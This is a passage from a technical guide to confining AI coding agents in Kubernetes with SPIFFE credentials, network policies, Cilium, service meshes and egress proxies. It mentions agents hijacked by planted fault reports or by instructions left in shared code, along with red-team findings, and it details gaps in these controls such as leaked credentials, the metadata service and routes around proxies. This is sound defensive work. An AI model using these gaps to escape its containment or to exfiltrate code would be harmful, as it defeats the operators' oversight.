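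The rules should also refuse pods that ask for access to the host machine, where they might read other pods' keys. The rules should cover changes to existing pods too, because Kubernetes allows a label to change while a pod is running. A pod's service account stays fixed, so it is a better selector than a label.

Careless selectors can undo this. A sample command in SPIFFE's registration instructions checks only that a workload is in the namespace "default", where Kubernetes puts pods if nobody specifies another. A company that copied the command would give every pod in that namespace the same name.

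Several other people and programs can put an agent in a group without using the starter. Anyone who can create registration entries can attach the publisher name to readers. Anyone who can edit a cloud trust policy can admit a new identity, and Microsoft lets an application's owner and holders of several administrator and developer roles do this. SPIRE also lets approved components collect credentials for other workloads. Under one method, the component supplies the selectors and SPIRE checks nothing further, so the component can impersonate any workload that SPIRE serves on that machine. In a newer, experimental interface, the component only points to a workload and SPIRE does the checks. The company should review who and what has these permissions as carefully as it reviews the starter's permissions.

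### Credentials that outlive their agents

Deleting a pod does not cancel its certificate. Suppose each code-repair agent receives its own one-hour certificate, which is never renewed or revoked. The server issues 1,200 an hour, so 1,200 are valid at any moment. Only 200 agents are running, so the other 1,000 certificates belong to deleted agents. A 15-minute lifetime would leave 300 valid certificates, 100 of them belonging to deleted agents.

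A leftover credential is harmless if the only copy disappeared with the pod. But the agent may have printed a credential file while investigating a fault, which would copy the contents to a log and to the outside supplier that runs the model. Someone who finds usable credentials there has up to 50 minutes after the agent's deletion to use them if they last an hour, or up to five minutes if they last 15.

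In SPIRE, a 15-minute certificate helps less than this suggests, because the node program renews it after 7.5 minutes. An agent deleted after ten minutes therefore leaves behind a second certificate that is valid for another 12.5 minutes. The table compares several certificate lifetimes, assuming that every agent has its own entry and runs for exactly ten minutes.

| Certificate lifetime | Issued per hour | Valid at any moment | From deleted agents | Longest time left after deletion |
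|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 1,200 | 43,200 | 43,000 | 35 h 50 min |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 50 min |
| 21 minutes | 1,200 | 420 | 220 | 11 min |
| 15 minutes, no renewal | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 5 min |
| 15 minutes, renewed at half | 2,400 | 600 | 350 | 12.5 min |
| 5 minutes, renewed at half | 4,800 | 400 | 50 | 2.5 min |

With SPIRE's normal renewal, a 21-minute certificate leaves fewer unexpired certificates behind than a 15-minute one, because the ten-minute agent finishes before renewal is due. The 36-hour row applies if the company turns on a SPIRE option meant to keep services running when the server is down. This option keeps at least 24 hours of validity in reserve and needs at least 12 more before renewal, which may suit a database but not a ten-minute agent.

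Fewer certificates do not always mean less risk. If all readers on a machine shared one certificate, only a handful would be valid at a time, but many readers that have since been deleted would have held each one.

Revocation could end a credential sooner, but SPIFFE has limited support for it. Its local service can deliver lists of revoked certificates, but these are optional. SPIRE can also withdraw an identity, after which the workload is supposed to stop using it, but someone who has stolen the credential can ignore this. Deleting a registration entry on schedule doesn't cancel credentials SPIRE has already issued, and the server's documentation describes the expiry date on entries as a data management feature rather than a security feature.

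The company can instead revoke names at its own enforcement points. If it adds every agent to a revoked list at deletion and removes the name when the certificate expires, the list holds 1,000 names with one-hour certificates and 220 with 21-minute ones. It could also use the kind of registry the National Security Agency recommends, which would list only the 200 live agents, and refuse all others. When an update is late, the revoked list lets a deleted agent's credential through, while the registry only blocks a new agent until the update arrives.

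Neither list helps with outside services that don't consult it, such as the package registry. For those, the company mostly has to rely on credentials expiring. It still needs revocation for its internal services, because if someone notices during an agent's third minute that it has been hijacked, even a five-minute certificate may have minutes left.

Short certificate lifetimes add little load to the server in this case. Issuing 4,800 certificates an hour means 1.3 a second, and SPIRE by default allows 500 signing requests a second from each network address. However, it allows only one node attestation attempt a second from each address. If each agent ran in its own virtual machine and all the machines shared one outgoing address, restarting 200 agents would take over three minutes.

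The risk of a server failure is a stronger reason for longer lifetimes. With five-minute certificates, running agents would start to lose access after two and a half minutes. With one-hour certificates, they could finish their work, but new agents would get no individual credentials in either case. Since every agent finishes within ten minutes, the service would stop by then anyway, so the longer lifetime would keep this company's service running for a few more minutes at most.

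Five-minute certificates with renewal therefore look best here, provided the agents' software can replace a certificate while running. If it can't, 21-minute certificates are a reasonable second choice. Lifetimes much shorter than five minutes would gain little, because computers' clocks differ and a system may accept a credential slightly after it expires.

### Making a copied credential useless

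A bearer token works for anybody who presents it. SPIRE's ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, and SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* describes how even a legitimate recipient could misuse one. If Alice sends Chuck a token that Bob also accepts, Chuck can present it to Bob and appear to be Alice. In the code-repair service, a reader's token that was valid for both the model endpoint and the repository would let the model supplier fetch the company's code. SPIFFE recommends that each token name a single recipient and expire quickly. Avirneni's sample token for Amazon lasts an hour, compared with SPIRE's default of five minutes.

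Proof of possession makes a copied token or certificate useless on its own. The credential contains a public key, and the agent holds the matching private key. When the agent connects, it signs data specific to that connection, and the other side checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copied the certificate from a log can't produce the signature. SPIRE's certificates work this way over encrypted connections.

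SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* gives tokens the same protection. The agent sends a signed proof with each request. Ideally, the proof covers the exact action and its details and expires within seconds. An attacker who intercepts the proof for reading ticket 745 then can't reuse it to read ticket 746, as long as the database checks that the proof matches the request. The WIT-SVID format is still new, and SPIRE's support for it is experimental. NIST recommends a similar method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for access tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting applications access.

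The protection fails if the thief also gets the private key. SPIRE gives the workload that key along with the certificate, so a fixer that can read its own files or memory may be able to leak both. A proxy can hold the key so that the agent can't read it, but someone who controls the agent can still use it to make requests under the agent's identity.

### Whether the credential identifies the pod or the process

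NHI Mgmt Group, which runs courses on machine identity, objects that checking a pod or a proxy may not show which process made a request. If a helper process in the pod holds the certificate and makes the connections, the other side has identified the helper rather than the agent. The group's article, which draws on a post by the vendor Riptides, calls for controls attached to the live process and favours enforcing them in the operating system's kernel.

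The 2020 *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes checks on both the machine and the process. SPIRE starts with the calling process's ID, and a company can set rules that match the user account running the process or the location of its program file.

But the company has to use those selectors. The readers' entry earlier in this section lists only a namespace and a service account, so every process in the pod matches it. This is riskiest for fixers, which run tests on code downloaded from outside. With a similar entry, a malicious library could open the local connection during a test and receive the fixer's certificate. To prevent this, the company could run the tests under a different user account and add the agent's account as a selector. It could also run them in a separate container, a walled-off part of the pod, with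 no access to the local connection.

The operating system reuses process numbers, so they have the same problem as network addresses. When a component asks SPIRE for a credential on behalf of process 4,211, it must make sure that the number hasn't passed to another process before the answer arrives. Under SPIFFE, the component is responsible for this check. On Linux, it can hold a reference that stays with the original process.

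On a developer's laptop, the agent often runs under the developer's own account, so checking the user account can't distinguish the agent from the developer. NIST suggests running local agents in a restricted container, which would also give SPIRE a way to distinguish them. No selector can detect a reader agent hijacked by a planted fault report, because its process and pod are still the expected ones.

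## Writing default-deny network rules for groups of agents

A certificate that names "code-repair/reader/5e1c" limits the reader's access only if some component between the reader and the ticket database checks that name, or something that stands for it, against a list of rules. Cloud security groups, Kubernetes network policies, Cilium and service meshes can all do this. They differ in what they check, and some allow all traffic until somebody writes a rule.

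Suppose the code-repair company runs readers, fixers and publishers in three Kubernetes namespaces with those names. The repository (port 443) and the ticket database (port 5432) run in two more namespaces of the same cluster. The model endpoint and the package registry are outside the cluster.

### Cloud security groups

A security group is a set of rules that a cloud provider applies to virtual machines and similar resources. Each rule gives a protocol, a range of ports, and either a source for inbound traffic or a destination for outbound traffic. The source can be an address or another security group. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a rule that uses another security group as its source counts as one rule no matter how many machines belong to that group.

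The ticket database's group would need one inbound rule:

- Source: security group "readers"
- Protocol and port: TCP, 5432

When a packet arrives, AWS compares its sender's address with the private addresses of the machines currently in the "readers" group. This is still an address rule, but AWS maintains the list. AWS also checks traffic leaving a machine, and it automatically allows replies to permitted connections.

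Group rules depend on addresses, which causes a problem when traffic passes through a device between two machines, such as an inspection appliance. AWS warns that a rule naming the other machine's group will not allow this traffic, and that the rule must give an address or range instead. A company that routes its agents through such a device therefore loses the advantage of group rules on that path.

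AWS security groups contain only allow rules. If a machine belongs to several groups, AWS combines their rules, so adding a reader's machine to a second, broader group widens its access, and nothing in the first group can narrow it.

A new AWS security group blocks all inbound traffic but allows all outbound traffic. This default is risky for agents because a hijacked reader agent can open an outbound connection and send the company's code to a stranger. The company has to remove the default outbound rule and list the permitted destinations. If it creates groups from a CloudFormation template (a file that describes the resources AWS should set up), AWS removes the default rule only when the template contains at least one outbound rule, so an empty list still allows all outbound traffic. For a group that should send nothing, AWS suggests a rule that permits traffic only to the machine itself.

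Each private network on AWS also comes with a default security group, whose inbound rule accepts traffic from all other members on every port (AWS, *Default security groups for your VPCs*). If all 200 agents' machines were in that group, any agent could connect to any other.

Pods on one machine normally share that machine's security groups, so the groups can separate readers from publishers only if the two types run on different machines.

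### Kubernetes network policies

Kubernetes has its own kind of rule, NetworkPolicy, which selects pods by label. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes its two parts: a selector for the pods that the policy covers, and lists of the connections that those pods may receive or open. The other end of a connection can be a set of pods, a namespace or a block of addresses. This policy lets readers reach the ticket database:

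```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: readers-to-tickets
  namespace: tickets
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: ticket-database
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: readers
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          type: reader
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
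      port: 5432
```

The first selector picks the database. "Ingress" means inbound traffic. The lines under "from" allow traffic only from senders in the "readers" namespace that also have the label "type: reader".

An extra dash before the second "podSelector" would create two separate conditions, either of which is enough, so Kubernetes would accept every pod in the "readers" namespace, along with any pod labelled "type: reader" in the database's own namespace. Running "kubectl describe" shows how Kubernetes interprets a policy. The namespace condition is more trustworthy than the pod condition because Kubernetes sets the namespace label itself and nobody can change it, while a pod's creator chooses its label.

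Kubernetes stores the policy, but the network plugin, the software that connects pods to one another, enforces it. If the plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect.

A pod that no policy selects can open and receive any connection. Once a policy selects it for one direction, only listed connections may pass in that direction, and the other direction stays as it was. The policy above therefore lets only readers connect to the database. It doesn't limit what the database can connect to, and it places no restrictions on the readers.

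A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends. If the company blocks outbound traffic from the "readers" namespace by default, readers need an outbound rule for the database in addition to the database's inbound rule. Four of the service's eight pairs of agent type and destination lead to the repository or the ticket database and need a rule at each end. The other four lead outside and need only an outbound rule, so the eight group rules become 12 entries.

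As of Kubernetes 1.36, a NetworkPolicy can't explicitly deny a connection, log a refused one or name a service as the destination. It covers TCP, UDP and SCTP, the protocols that carry most application traffic. For other protocols, such as ICMP, which the "ping" command uses, the result depends on the network plugin. A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on, so a reader agent can reach any program that listens there.

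### Cilium's numeric identities

Cilium is a network plugin that applies Kubernetes policies and adds its own. It compares numbers instead of labels. When a pod starts, Cilium looks up the pod's set of security-relevant labels in a store that all machines share. If the set is already there, the pod gets the set's number. Otherwise Cilium creates a new one. Cilium's *Terminology* calls this number the pod's identity, and it is valid across the cluster.

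All 100 readers would share one identity, say 41,207. The rule for the ticket database would be:

- Applies to: pods labelled "app: ticket-database"
- Allowed sender: pods labelled "type: reader" in namespace "readers" (identity 41,207)
- Port: 5432

When one reader finishes and another starts, the rule and the number stay the same. According to Cilium's *Policy Enforcement*, each machine checks both the packets leaving its pods and the packets arriving at them. The check runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an agent in an ordinary pod can't alter it.

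The receiving machine needs the sender's number. If Cilium wraps packets in an outer packet to carry them between machines, it can include the number in the outer packet. According to Cilium, this saves the receiver a lookup. Without the outer packet, the receiver must look up the number by the sender's address. An outdated entry in that lookup could cause the error that Sun and Kohavi staged, in which a new pod was mistaken for the previous holder of its address.

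Cilium's documentation is inconsistent about which labels determine identity by default. The terminology page includes only labels that begin with "id.", while *Limiting Identity-Relevant Labels* includes all labels apart from a list of exceptions. The company should set the list itself. If the list omits the labels that distinguish readers from publishers, both get the same identity and no rule can treat them differently. If it includes a label with each agent's own name or ticket number, Cilium creates 1,200 identities an hour instead of keeping three, and it supports only a limited number. The company should put the individual names it needs for tracing in the certificates.

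Cilium gives almost everything outside the cluster a single identity, "world". A rule that allows fixers to reach "world" on port 443 would let them reach the registry and most of the internet, so rules for outside sites need to specify addresses or domain names.

Like Kubernetes, Cilium by default allows all traffic to and from a pod until a policy selects it. CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that the first such policy immediately switches the pod from allowing everything to refusing everything unlisted. If the fixers have been running without any policy and the company adds one that allows them to reach the registry, every fixer loses access to the model endpoint and the repository, even though the policy appears only to grant access.

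Cilium also has an "always" mode, which blocks unlisted traffic for every pod whether or not a policy selects it, and a "never" mode, which turns off policy enforcement. The "always" mode is the closest setting here to true default deny.

When Cilium refuses an outbound connection, it normally drops the packets without a reply, according to Cilium's *Policy Enforcement Modes*, so the agent waits until the attempt times out. A one-minute wait uses up a tenth of a reader agent's ten-minute lifetime, and the agent may then treat the service as down and look for another way to reach it. An experimental option sends an explicit refusal instead, which seems worth trying for agents because the model can then report that the connection was refused.

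### Certificates and requests in a service mesh

A service mesh is a set of proxies that carry the traffic between an organisation's services. In the design that Chandramouli and Butcher describe, a proxy runs beside each service and intercepts everything the service sends and receives. Other proxies at the edge of the cluster handle traffic entering and leaving. The proxies use certificates to prove the services' identities to one another and encrypt the connection, so the services don't need code to do either.

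NIST's sample rule has five conditions:

- Applies to: pods labelled "app: service-2"
- Caller: cluster.local/ns/service-1/sa/service-1
- Port: 443
- Method: GET
- Path: /public

The caller's name consists of a trust domain, a namespace ("ns") and a service account ("sa"). When Service 1 requests the page "/public", its proxy connects to Service 2's proxy and the two exchange certificates. Service 2's proxy checks the signature on Service 1's certificate, reads the caller's name from the certificate, and compares the name, port, method and path with the rule. It passes the request on only if all of them match.

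A port-level rule for the same pair could specify only that Service 1 may connect to Service 2 on port 443. The two rules give different results when Service 1 makes a type of request it isn't permitted to make. POST, in the second row, is the web command for submitting data.

| Request to Service 2 on port 443 | Port-level rule | NIST's mesh rule |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 sends GET /public | allowed | allowed |
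| Service 1 sends POST /public | allowed | refused |
| Service 1 sends GET /admin | allowed | refused |
| Service 3 sends GET /public | refused | refused |

The proxies check certificates only when a connection opens. Chandramouli and Butcher think checking at every request would disrupt response times too much, and instead recommend short connections that last as long as the certificate or as little as 15 to 30 minutes. Even a 15-minute connection can outlast an agent that runs for ten minutes. If the company revokes a reader's name in its third minute, a proxy that checks the revoked list only when a connection opens may keep serving that reader until it finishes. The proxy should check the list at each request, or close the reader's open connections when the company revokes its name.

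Some newer meshes don't place a proxy beside each service. Chandramouli and Butcher left them out in 2023 because companies had barely begun to use them. In *Agents, MCP, and Kubernetes, Part 2*, a post for the software vendor Mirantis, Ramhit and Khvastunov use one such design, Istio's ambient mode, for a group of code-review agents. Each machine has one proxy, which takes the caller's name from its certificate and checks it against the destination's policies. This proxy doesn't read the requests, so the company has to add a second kind, called a waypoint proxy, to limit methods and paths.

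In Ramhit and Khvastunov's policy set, an orchestrator agent can call two other agents and two tool servers, and each of those four can reach one outside service. One agent can reach only OpenAI's interface and another only Anthropic's, so neither could use a stolen key for the other's model from inside the cluster. Ramhit and Khvastunov report no attacks or measurements, but their policies show how few connections a system of several agents might need.

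They describe refusal as the mesh's default, but in their setup it comes from a policy file that sets the namespace to default deny. They wouldn't need that file if the mesh refused unlisted calls on its own. The code-repair company should write such a file too.

A mesh rule does not affect traffic that bypasses the proxies. Chandramouli and Butcher require an enforcement point that nothing can bypass, so the company still needs network rules that block direct connections.

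### Separating readers from publishers at the repository

Security groups, NetworkPolicy and Cilium's basic rules can distinguish readers from publishers, but they can only allow or block each group's connections to the repository on port 443. Readers need that port to fetch code, so these rules can't stop them from submitting code too.

A mesh rule can cover the content of the request, though a copy of NIST's example would fail. Git, the program that most developers use to manage code, sends a POST request even when it only fetches, so a rule that limited readers to GET would stop them from working. The path tells the two operations apart. When Git runs over the web, it fetches through a path that ends in "git-upload-pack" and submits through one that ends in "git-receive-pack". The names describe the server's side of the exchange. The rules would be:

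- Readers, fixers and publishers: GET on paths ending in "/info/refs", and POST on paths ending in "/git-upload-pack"
- Publishers only: POST on paths ending in "/git-receive-pack"

The proxy must be able to read the request, so the agent has to send it unencrypted and let the proxy encrypt it. Git can also run over SSH, an encrypted protocol that the proxy can't read, so the company should keep the SSH port closed.

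A mesh is a lot of software to run for one distinction, and the company could make it in two simpler ways. The first is Cilium, which can also limit methods and paths, as in its example of a front end that may only fetch numbered records under "/userdata". Chandramouli and Butcher's objection that such network policies typically can't evaluate requests therefore doesn't apply to Cilium's web rules. However, Cilium identifies the caller by its labels, not its certificate. The second is to keep a read-only copy of the repository at a separate address. Port-level rules would then be enough to limit readers and fixers to the copy and let publishers reach the original. The company would have to keep the copy current so that fixers don't repair old code.

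### What each mechanism allows before anyone writes a rule

The defaults are easy to confuse, particularly for a company that uses security groups for its machines and NetworkPolicy for its pods.

| Starting state | Inbound | Outbound |
|---|---|---|
| Machine in a new AWS security group | refused | allowed |
| Machine in an AWS network's default group | allowed from other members | allowed |
| Pod that no NetworkPolicy selects | allowed | allowed |
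| Pod that only an inbound NetworkPolicy selects | listed connections only | allowed |
| Pod under Cilium's "default" mode, no policy | allowed | allowed |
| Pod under Cilium's "always" mode, no policy | refused | refused |

Outbound traffic is open by default in every row except the last. These defaults suit ordinary servers, which mostly need protection from incoming connections. An agent usually makes many connections and receives none, so the company has to write its outbound rules with the most care.

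### The order of work

The company should put the rules in place before the first agent starts. If the service is already running, the company should apply the first three steps together, because the first step alone would stop every agent.

1. Refuse all traffic in both directions. In Kubernetes, this takes one policy for each namespace, with an empty selector that covers every pod, so the code-repair service needs five. The policy must list both directions by name. If that field is missing, Kubernetes assumes inbound only, unless the policy contains outbound rules. A policy called "deny-all" with no rules and no such field would leave the outbound side open.

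2. Allow name lookup. Agents find the repository by its name, and the cluster's name service (DNS) turns the name into an address. Refusing all outbound traffic blocks these lookups too. Each agent namespace needs a rule that permits them, preferably only to the cluster's own name service.

3. Allow the eight listed pairs, with rules at both ends where the destination is in the cluster. Kanagalingam, in *Zero Trust for Autonomous Agents*, gives each agent its own namespace along with its local tools, and has software generate the network policies from a list of declared connections. The slides report no results, but generating both ends from one list would prevent the common failure where somebody writes only one of them.

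4. Block the cloud provider's metadata service.

5. Block traffic between agents unless a task needs it.

The metadata service needs a separate step because ordinary rules often miss it. Software on a cloud machine can query this service, at the fixed address 169.254.169.254, for information about the machine, which often includes a temporary credential with the machine's cloud rights. An agent that obtains this credential can act as the machine, so the company's division of agents into readers, fixers and publishers no longer limits it.

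The eight pairs don't include the metadata address, but a broader rule can allow it. For instance, if the company allows fixers to reach any outside address on port 80, the rule should list the metadata address as an exception. A security group can't block it, because AWS doesn't apply security groups to metadata traffic. Security groups also don't filter lookups through Amazon's DNS service, but AWS offers a separate DNS firewall for those.

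Turning off the metadata service for the whole machine would also cut off SPIRE's node program, which gets its Amazon identity document there. Red Hat notes that this program runs directly on the machine's network, where pod policies don't apply. A pod policy can therefore block pods from reaching the service without blocking the node program.

Default deny needs few exceptions for traffic between agents. The code-repair agents don't need to call one another if the programs that start them pass the findings along. Ramhit and Khvastunov's agents do need some calls, but only the orchestrator may make them, so a hijacked review agent can't give orders directly to the others. Network rules don't stop agents from leaving text for one another in a shared system, though. A hijacked publisher could submit a file containing instructions, which every reader that later fetched the code could read.

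### Mistakes from Red Hat's deployments

Red Hat wrote strict policies for several namespaces of a reference system, which includes a secrets store, a login server and SPIRE. Red Hat lists seven mistakes it says it saw repeatedly, but gives no counts.

| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Policies for individual pods without a default-deny policy underneath | A pod that matches no policy can reach other namespaces and the internet |
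| Rules for inbound traffic only | A hijacked pod can look up every service, query the Kubernetes control interface and send data out |
| Rules that ignore differences between platforms | Name lookups fail, or a policy doesn't apply to some pods |
| No trial on a running cluster | The policy looks correct, but services lose connections or don't recover after a restart |
| A faulty condition in the template that produces the policy | The policy is missing from the cluster and no error appears |
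| A narrow policy meant to restrict a broader one | Connections that the narrow policy omits still succeed |
| A namespace without its own default-deny policy | Pods in that namespace have no restrictions |

Red Hat demonstrated the first mistake by starting a rogue pod beside an application and its database. An inbound policy protected the database, but the rogue pod could still reach the store of secrets, the central security server and the public internet. In the code-repair service, a new type of agent started without the usual labels would have the same unrestricted access.

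OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, needs some different rules. Its DNS service listens on port 5353, so a rule that allows only the usual port 53 leaves pods unable to look up names. The Kubernetes API server appears under node addresses after translation, so a rule that selects it by namespace doesn't match, and the rule has to specify port 6443 alone. Network policies don't apply to pods that use the host's network directly. Red Hat advises recording these pods as known exceptions, but for agents, the admission rules against host access should reject them instead.

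Red Hat attributes the missing policy to templates that receive the text "true" where they expect a true-or-false value. This detail is doubtful, because Helm, the tool that fills in these templates, normally treats any non-empty text as true, so the condition Red Hat prints should still produce the policy. The text "false" would be more likely to cause surprises. Still, a template whose condition fails does omit the policy without an error, so the company should check for the policy in the cluster and not only in its files.

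Five of the seven mistakes can leave every agent working normally: the missing base policy, the open outbound side, the faulty template, the ineffective narrow policy and the forgotten namespace. They then cause no failed tasks for anyone to investigate, whereas a missing allow rule stops an agent within minutes and somebody fixes it. Repairs will therefore tend to loosen the rules over time, unless the company also tests connections that should fail.

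Each namespace needs its own default-deny policy, so the more namespaces there are, the easier it is to miss one. Kubernetes developers have introduced cluster-wide policies for administrators, but a strict cluster-wide denial overrides the policies of individual namespaces, so application teams can't open the connections they need. A newer baseline version denies traffic by default but lets those teams override it. Red Hat still prefers a template that creates the default-deny policy in each namespace, because cluster-wide rules lack the detail that individual applications need and can break software that creates its own pods. With only five namespaces, the code-repair company can follow that advice and also use the baseline to cover a sixth namespace if somebody adds one without its own policy.

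## Limiting which outside sites an agent can reach

Two of the code-repair service's destinations, the model endpoint and the package registry, belong to other companies. Kubernetes labels don't apply outside the cluster, so a rule such as "fixers may reach the registry" can identify only the sender by group. The rule identifies the destination by domain name, such as registry.example, but the packets a firewall checks carry IP addresses.

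The owner of an outside site can change its IP addresses at any time. Many sites also share addresses because they sit behind the same load balancer (a device that spreads requests over several servers) or content delivery network. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* gives the example of compute.googleapis.com, which uses the same range of addresses as Google's other cloud APIs. A rule that allows traffic to those addresses therefore allows access to all of these APIs.

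Even so, a company can't simply leave port 443 open to every site. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by NVIDIA's own red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Missing outbound controls were among the four failings the team saw most often in agents it exploited. Where a company had tight outbound controls, the team had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable because the agent sometimes began to refuse requests. NVIDIA gives no counts, so these findings rest on experienced testers' judgement.

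### Two sandboxes and one rule for GitHub

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents in isolated pods, which it calls sandboxes. Its *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates a rule that combines a group with a domain name. (FQDN stands for "fully qualified domain name", a site's complete name.) The demonstration uses Cilium because a standard NetworkPolicy can identify outside destinations only by IP address.

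Both sandboxes run in one namespace. Sandbox A has the label "demo.identity: team-a" and the service account "sa-team-a", and sandbox B has the equivalents for team B. There are three policies:

1. Both teams may look up names through the cluster's DNS service. Since this policy selects both sandboxes for outbound traffic, Cilium now refuses everything else they try to send.
2. Team A may connect to github.com on port 443.
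3. Team B may connect to github.com on port 443. The operator leaves this one out at first.

With the first two policies in place, each sandbox tries to download a small repository from GitHub. Sandbox A succeeds. Sandbox B gets GitHub's address from the DNS service, but Cilium drops the sandbox's packets to that address, and the test times out after 30 seconds. The operator then applies the third policy, and the same command in sandbox B succeeds.

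According to Agent Sandbox, deleting both service accounts would not change the results, because the policies select sandboxes by label. The project keeps the accounts as good practice, and because they could later control which stored files a sandbox may read in Google's cloud. Each sandbox therefore has a label as its network identity and a service account as its cloud identity, and a company that moves an agent to a different team has to change both.

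This also means that anyone who can relabel sandbox B as "team-a" can give it access to GitHub. Cilium's *Using Kubernetes Constructs In Policy* shows that a policy can also select a pod by its service account, which Cilium turns into the label "io.cilium.k8s.policy.serviceaccount". The code-repair company should select its fixers by that label, since a pod's service account stays fixed.

The demonstration tests the mechanism well, but with only two sandboxes and one site. Outbound policies also don't apply to the download of a pod's software image, because the machine running the pod does the downloading. A sandbox that can't connect to anything will still start with whatever image its creator chose, so the company still needs admission rules to check the image.

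### How Cilium turns a name into addresses

Cilium has to work out which addresses belong to github.com, and it does so by watching name lookups. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* and Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describe the process, which for a fixer would go as follows:

1. The fixer asks the cluster's DNS service for the address of registry.example.
2. A DNS proxy on the fixer's machine intercepts the question and checks whether the fixer may look up that name.
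3. If so, the proxy passes the question on and records the addresses in the answer.
4. Cilium adds those addresses to an address rule for the pods whose policy lists registry.example.
5. The fixer connects, and Cilium checks the address and port.

The last step is an ordinary address check, and Cilium says name rules share all the limitations of address rules. If the registry and a file-sharing site use the same address, a rule allowing one lets fixers reach both. Google's version also works at the address level and has the same weakness.

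The rule also depends on honest answers to the lookups, because a dishonest DNS server could add any address to the permitted list. Cilium therefore advises companies to intercept only lookups that go to the cluster's own DNS service.

Large sites can also cause failures. By default, Cilium keeps at most 50 addresses per name for each pod and drops the oldest unused ones after that. Google Cloud limits a policy to 50 addresses in total. An agent's connections to a site with hundreds of addresses may fail intermittently.

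Patterns also need care, since "*.github.com" covers support.github.com but not github.com itself. Agent Sandbox suggests widening its rule to that pattern if a download unexpectedly fails, but a company that does so should keep the original entry as well. An exact name matches only itself, so in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod with an exact rule for another GitHub name times out when it tries to reach support.github.com.

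Rules based on site names don't necessarily limit DNS lookups. Under Google's policies, a pod can look up any name, even if it can't connect to the address it gets back. The lookup can still carry information out, because the DNS service forwards it to servers outside the company. Cilium can restrict lookups to listed names, but some common software images treat a refused lookup as a complete failure and stop before trying the right name. The company can fix this by setting Cilium to answer "no such name" instead of "refused".

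Despite these limits, name rules are easy to add because they require no changes to the agents' software and no new certificates. According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, pods with name rules may slow down above 1,000 requests a second, but an agent that waits for a language model between steps will rarely come close to that rate.

### Sending all requests through a proxy

An outbound proxy makes connections on the agents' behalf. The agent's software requests registry.example by name, and the proxy checks that name against a list before connecting, so it can allow the registry and refuse a file-sharing site at the same IP address. According to the cloud consultancy DoiT, some firewalls, including AWS Network Firewall, get the same result by reading the domain name in passing traffic.

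A CNCF post from July 2026 describes such a boundary. NGINX, a widely used web server that can also act as a proxy, handles all traffic to and from the agent, and firewall rules drop any outbound traffic that bypasses it. NGINX also records every request in the format of OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data, so the company can match a user's instruction with the outside calls that followed.

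The author tried the design on a single machine running NGINX, a collector for the records, a language model and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one configuration, NGINX blocked every site except nginx.org and the search engine duckduckgo.com. The author acknowledges that the boundary controls where the agent connects but can't determine whether its decisions are correct or safe. The proxy also adds a component to secure and monitor, and the author regards it as one layer among several. The post reports no attempts to break through the boundary, so the trial shows that the parts work together but not how well they would withstand an attack.

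As in a service mesh, agents could bypass the proxy without those firewall rules. LangWatch, which sells a coding agent, acknowledges this weakness in its own product. Once a customer allows outside connections, a hijacked agent can connect directly to an outside address, and the standard setup records the connection but doesn't block it. To make the proxy compulsory, customers must turn on an option that needs Cilium to enforce it.

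The proxy must also identify which type of agent is calling. CNCF's trial had only one agent, so one list of sites was enough. The code-repair company could have the proxy check the agents' SPIFFE certificates, but running one proxy for each agent type would be simpler. A network policy would let only fixers reach the fixers' proxy, and only that proxy would have the registry on its list. The only outside addresses in the cluster's network rules would then be the ones the proxies need.

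This kind of proxy can see that an agent is connected to github.com, but not which repository it has opened or whether it is reading or writing, because almost all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses.

### Decrypting and checking the request

To see that much, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. Encryption normally prevents this, because the agent's software checks that the server it reaches holds a valid certificate for the site's name. Companies usually solve this by creating their own certificate authority, an issuer whose certificates the agents' software will accept. As Cilium's guide to inspection explains, the company uses this authority to make a substitute certificate for each site it wants to inspect. The proxy presents the substitute to the agent, decrypts and checks the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

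The proxy can now apply rules about a request's method, path and header contents. When a request breaks one of these rules, Cilium returns an "access denied" message, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a dropped connection to time out.

Every program that connects to an inspected site has to trust the new authority. Many programs use the operating system's list of trusted authorities, but others, including Java programs and AWS's command-line tool, may keep their own. This is easier to set up for readers, which run little besides Git and a search tool, than for fixers, which run whatever build and test tools a repair needs. Anyone who has the private keys for the substitute certificates could read the traffic, so the company must guard the keys and keep them in a namespace that the agents can't access.

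Companies can avoid substitute certificates by having agents send their requests unencrypted, as with the mesh rules for the repository. In Istio's *Egress Gateways with TLS Origination*, a gateway receives the unencrypted request and opens an encrypted connection to the outside site. However, the company then has to protect the connection between the agent and the gateway in some other way, and many tools accept only HTTPS addresses.

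Microsoft offers several inspection levels for its sandboxes. Azure's *Control egress* recommends the lowest level that supports the rules a company needs, but on this service even a simple default-deny list requires full inspection. The "Partial" level can only alter requests to selected sites and can't block any, and "None" turns off the outbound policy. Full inspection also blocks most non-web traffic, which suits agents that need only web access.

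| Method | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name rule based on lookups | Addresses and ports | Sites that share an address | A trusted DNS service; limits on addresses per name |
| Proxy that reads the site's name | Sites, even at one address | Pages, accounts and actions on one site | A proxy to run, and network rules that block every other route |
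| Proxy that decrypts requests | Pages, methods, and accounts named in the path | Harmless and harmful content in a permitted request | Certificates, keys to guard, and changes to each agent's software |

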